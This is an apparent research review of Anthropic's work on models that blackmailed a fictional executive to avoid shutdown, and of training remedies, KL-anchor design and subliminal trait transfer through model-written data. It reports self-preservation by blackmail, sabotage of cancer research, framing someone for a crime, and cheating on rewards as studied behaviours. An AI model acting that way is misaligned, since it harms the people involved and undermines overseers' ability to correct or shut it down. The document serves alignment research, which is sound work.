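Anthropic's work on blackmail is the most detailed public account of a developer finding an unwanted disposition, tracing it to pretraining and removing it. In 2025, in controlled simulations described in *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic gave models a goal to pursue and control of a fictional company's email. The models learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of runs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally often, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80% of runs.

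In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three explanations for the conduct. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded it by accident, it might have been a side effect of training on other tasks, or safety training might not have covered this kind of situation, so that the model fell back on its pretraining prior. They conclude that the third is largely right.

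Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the same work, describes a scaled-down run of the company's post-training on a smaller model. Misalignment should have risen during the run if post-training had been causing it, but it fell slightly and soon levelled off. The run concentrated on alignment data, so it is weaker evidence against the possibility that training on other tasks caused misalignment as a side effect.

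Kutasov and colleagues also varied the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved often when the AI was called Claude, and much more often when it had a randomly chosen name. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude, and the scenario drew the model away from that character.

### Reasons worked better than examples

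The team first tried training on near-copies of the test. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, and kept only the responses in which the model declined to do so. They then measured Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment by averaging its results on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misalignment |
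|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, declining | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with better reasoning in the responses | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice, without the final rewriting step | about 3 million | 19% |

Every example in the second row showed the right action in almost the same situation as the test, yet the rate fell by only seven points. To get better responses, the team added instructions when generating the data and deleted them before training. These instructions told the model, for example, to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules. The model still declined, but it now discussed why, and that change accounts for the drop from 15% to about 3%.

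The advice data gave the dilemma to the user instead of the AI. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act without human approval on more of the network. The AI weighs the speed of attacks against the risk of blackouts and leaves the decision to the people responsible. None of the examples shows an AI with tools facing its own shutdown, but 3 million tokens of them matched 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit.

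Most of this benefit came from the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, close to the starting rate. The subject of the examples therefore mattered less than the quality of the reasoning in them.

The team then worked on the pretraining prior more directly. Before teaching a base model to chat, they trained it on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as the team added documents, up to about 350 million tokens. These rates come from one test and a less thoroughly trained model, so they can't be compared with those in the table.

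The model learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from the same material in question-and-answer form. Adding about 12,000 stories, which described a character's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions, cut misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues state that the stories did not target blackmail or similar scenarios, although The Next Web describes the fictional AIs as facing the same kind of predicament as in the test.

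To see whether the gains would last, the team put four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on the constitutional documents, through reinforcement learning. The better-aligned versions kept their lead throughout. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which training on the documents also promotes. The experiment therefore does not show that the gains would survive a reward that favours bad behaviour, and the team do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage it.

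### Was science fiction the source?

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. The company's public statement, quoted in The Next Web, is more confident. Two findings support the science fiction explanation. Misbehaviour rose when the AI in the scenario was not Claude, and it fell significantly after training on 14 million tokens of stories about good AIs, followed only by ordinary chat data.

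Neither finding identifies science fiction as the source. Giving the model a different name moves it away from its safety training, regardless of what it falls back on. Good stories might also reduce blackmail with another origin, because they supply values and reasoning that the model can use in any situation. The writers of these stories had the constitution to refer to, so the stories conveyed its content as well as a kinder picture of AI. A direct test would remove only fiction about AI from pretraining, but the team did not run one.

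The test scenario could also explain the behavior. The model was instructed to serve American interests, and in its stated reasoning it argued that a shutdown would prevent this. A model could reach that conclusion from its assigned goal and the facts in the emails, without drawing on stories about rebellious machines. Human writing also contains plenty of blackmail by people. The similar rates across companies could come from a common source in web text or from a scenario that pushes any capable model the same way.

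Other experiments support a broader version of the diagnosis. Tice and colleagues found that removing discussion of AI from pretraining reduced misaligned choices but left many of them. In OpenAI's test with a reasoning model, extra documents about misaligned AI did not make its behaviour as an agent worse. It is reasonable to conclude that the disposition came largely from pretraining and that safety training did not affect it. It is much less certain which texts were responsible.

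Anthropic states that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both trained on near-copies of that test. Sonnet 4.5 scored nearly zero, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which did not train on the near-copies. The score of Opus 4.5 is therefore better evidence of success. The experimental models were pretrained before the test was published, so they could not have read about it, but newer models may have. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tested.

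### Changing what the anchor preserves

Developers can filter out the texts that carry a disposition if they can identify them, or add examples of good behaviour if they know what it looks like. Tice and colleagues found that adding favourable portrayals of AI worked better than filtering and about as well as doing both. The additions lowered average performance on seven general benchmarks by at most four percentage points. Training each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, so repeating pretraining for every newly discovered disposition would be expensive. However, adding the documents late in pretraining gave most of the benefit.

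When a self-training loop retains human text, changes meant to remove a disposition must also be made to that text, or it will bring the disposition back. The reference data designed by Wei and colleagues show that a developer can choose what such text guarantees. The anchor stays in place throughout, so the loop is still protected against new drift, but the filter may remove useful material by mistake.

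**Correcting the reference first.** Developers can also correct the model, freeze the corrected version and use it as the reference for all later training. The KL penalty then keeps a disposition that does not affect reward at the corrected rate. Anthropic's four-version experiment is indirect evidence that a better starting point leads to a better result. This approach requires a test for the disposition that differs from the correction data. If the correction cuts blackmail to 1% but leaves some untested form of sabotage at 60%, the new anchor preserves the 60% too.

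The reference also has to contain the behaviour that should replace the old one. Cha and Cho therefore argue that developers should align a large model before compressing it, since compression tends to remove rare behaviours. They say a missing behaviour is hard to teach later because the model never samples it and the penalty for leaving the reference becomes enormous. The first obstacle is usually more serious. If the reference gives a response once in a billion tries, a run that samples a million responses has a 0.1% chance of producing it at all. Training the model to always give that response would produce a divergence of 20.7 nats, which at $\beta=0.04$ subtracts only 0.83 from the reward.

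Preference pairs can supply the missing response directly. The model and the reference are identical at the start of DPO training, so the quantity inside $\sigma$ is zero and the gradient is as large as for any other pair, even if the reference gives the preferred response a low probability. Cha and Cho argue instead that this low probability makes the gradient vanish, so DPO would barely learn from such pairs. But suppose the preferred response starts out a million times less likely than the rejected one and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.1. The gradient is still about 40% of its initial size when the model gives the two responses equal probability. Written examples should therefore avoid much of the problem at low $\beta$, though the gradient shrinks sooner at higher $\beta$.

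If the loop is already running, the developer can correct the current model and make it the new reference. The evidence that this helps with dispositions is mostly theoretical. Earlier work on resetting the reference measured reward and task performance. Cha and Cho cite studies of repeated alignment in which a stronger reference led to a better final model.

Updating the reference is risky because it also accepts every other change made since the last update. If the model has come to fabricate less but flatter more, a new reference would preserve both changes, whereas the old one would limit the flattery but increase fabrication again. A developer should therefore compare the candidate with the original reference on a wide range of dispositions, and update only after a deliberate correction rather than on a schedule.

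Setting a target rate avoids this trade-off for a single disposition, because the objective specifies the rate instead of preserving the anchor's. Dispositions without a target still follow the anchor. Ferrara and colleagues showed that this method can work for names in signatures. It requires a reliable way to detect the behaviour and a defensible target, which for blackmail is zero.

The developer can also discard the old model's weights and train a new model on the corrected model's responses. In one test, Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the outputs of another that had been trained with reinforcement learning, and found that it reproduced the other model's balance between learning and forgetting. A model can therefore learn good behaviour from another model's text, without repeating the training that produced it.

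A student that never went through the bad training should also lack the hidden tendency to relapse that Huang, Chen and Dong describe, although they did not test this. The advantage disappears if the disposition came from pretraining and the student has the same pretraining. The student then falls back on its pretrained behaviour in any situation that the teacher's responses do not cover, which is how Claude 4's problem arose. A student with different pretraining avoids that problem but has its own dispositions. Distillation can also lose rare behaviours, including wanted ones such as refusing an unusual, dangerous request.

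### Text written by models

Most of these remedies depend on text written by a language model, which has dispositions of its own. Some are easy to see, such as reusing the same names. Anthropic's instructions for generating documents forbade Chen, Sarah and Emily, among others, for this reason. Other dispositions may leave no visible trace in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through unrelated data, an effect they named subliminal learning.

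*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains more than numbers, and fine-tune a student on the rest without the instruction. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than before. Reading or filtering the data would not reveal the problem.

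This effect matters for self-training because it is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, as they normally do in a loop. It is also a possible objection to using Claude to correct Claude. Sonnet 4, which wrote the first drafts of the advice data, itself showed misalignment in 22% of test runs. Training on the finished data cut that rate to about 1%, so the visible content outweighed any hidden signal for this disposition. The data may still have passed on some other trait that nobody measured.

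Later work has narrowed the conditions under which hidden transfer happens. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Transfer was strongest when the set of added weights was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on context. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training, it named them 50.4% of the time when the test used the same opening instructions as the training data, and 12.9% of the time with no opening instructions.

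These are reasons to doubt that subliminal learning would undermine documents added in pretraining, where developers train all the weights and the contexts vary. But the experiments mostly concern favourite animals in two small models. Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent transfer in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Using a different model as the writer should reduce the risk further. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer through number lists between OLMo and Qwen models, in both directions and for three animals, and found none. With an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers, the Qwen student named tigers 2.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% before training. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits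 transferred between models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Replacement documents for pretraining also cover a broad range, by design. Tice and colleagues used six writer models from several companies, which makes it less likely that one writer's habits dominate, but habits that all six share could still transfer.

An anchor can itself provide some protection. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on data from teacher models with a favourite animal. The data were numbers in one setting and worked solutions to school mathematics problems in the other. They added a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, kept it at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, and then reduced it steadily to zero.

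| Average change from the original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the early penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the teacher's animal, number data | +3.0 points | +0.2 |
| Probability of the teacher's animal, mathematics data | +3.3 points | +0.9 |
| Mathematics score | +23.0 points | +22.2 |

The penalty removed most of the unwanted transfer with little loss of performance on average, although Llama-3-8B lost about seven points of its improvement in mathematics. Penalties applied late in training worked less well because the student had already begun to pick up the preference. Paraphrasing the prompts was less reliable, and freezing some of the model's layers only partly reduced the transfer and also slowed the learning of mathematics.

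A developer who drops the anchor to remove an old disposition therefore loses a defence against new ones in the replacement data. In these experiments the unwanted influence came from the teacher, so staying close to the original model limited it. If the original model already has the unwanted disposition, the same early penalty slows its removal. Yanagisawa and colleagues also found that a weaker constant penalty kept most of the mathematics gains while still suppressing much of the transfer. This suggests that the developer could reduce the penalty without removing it.
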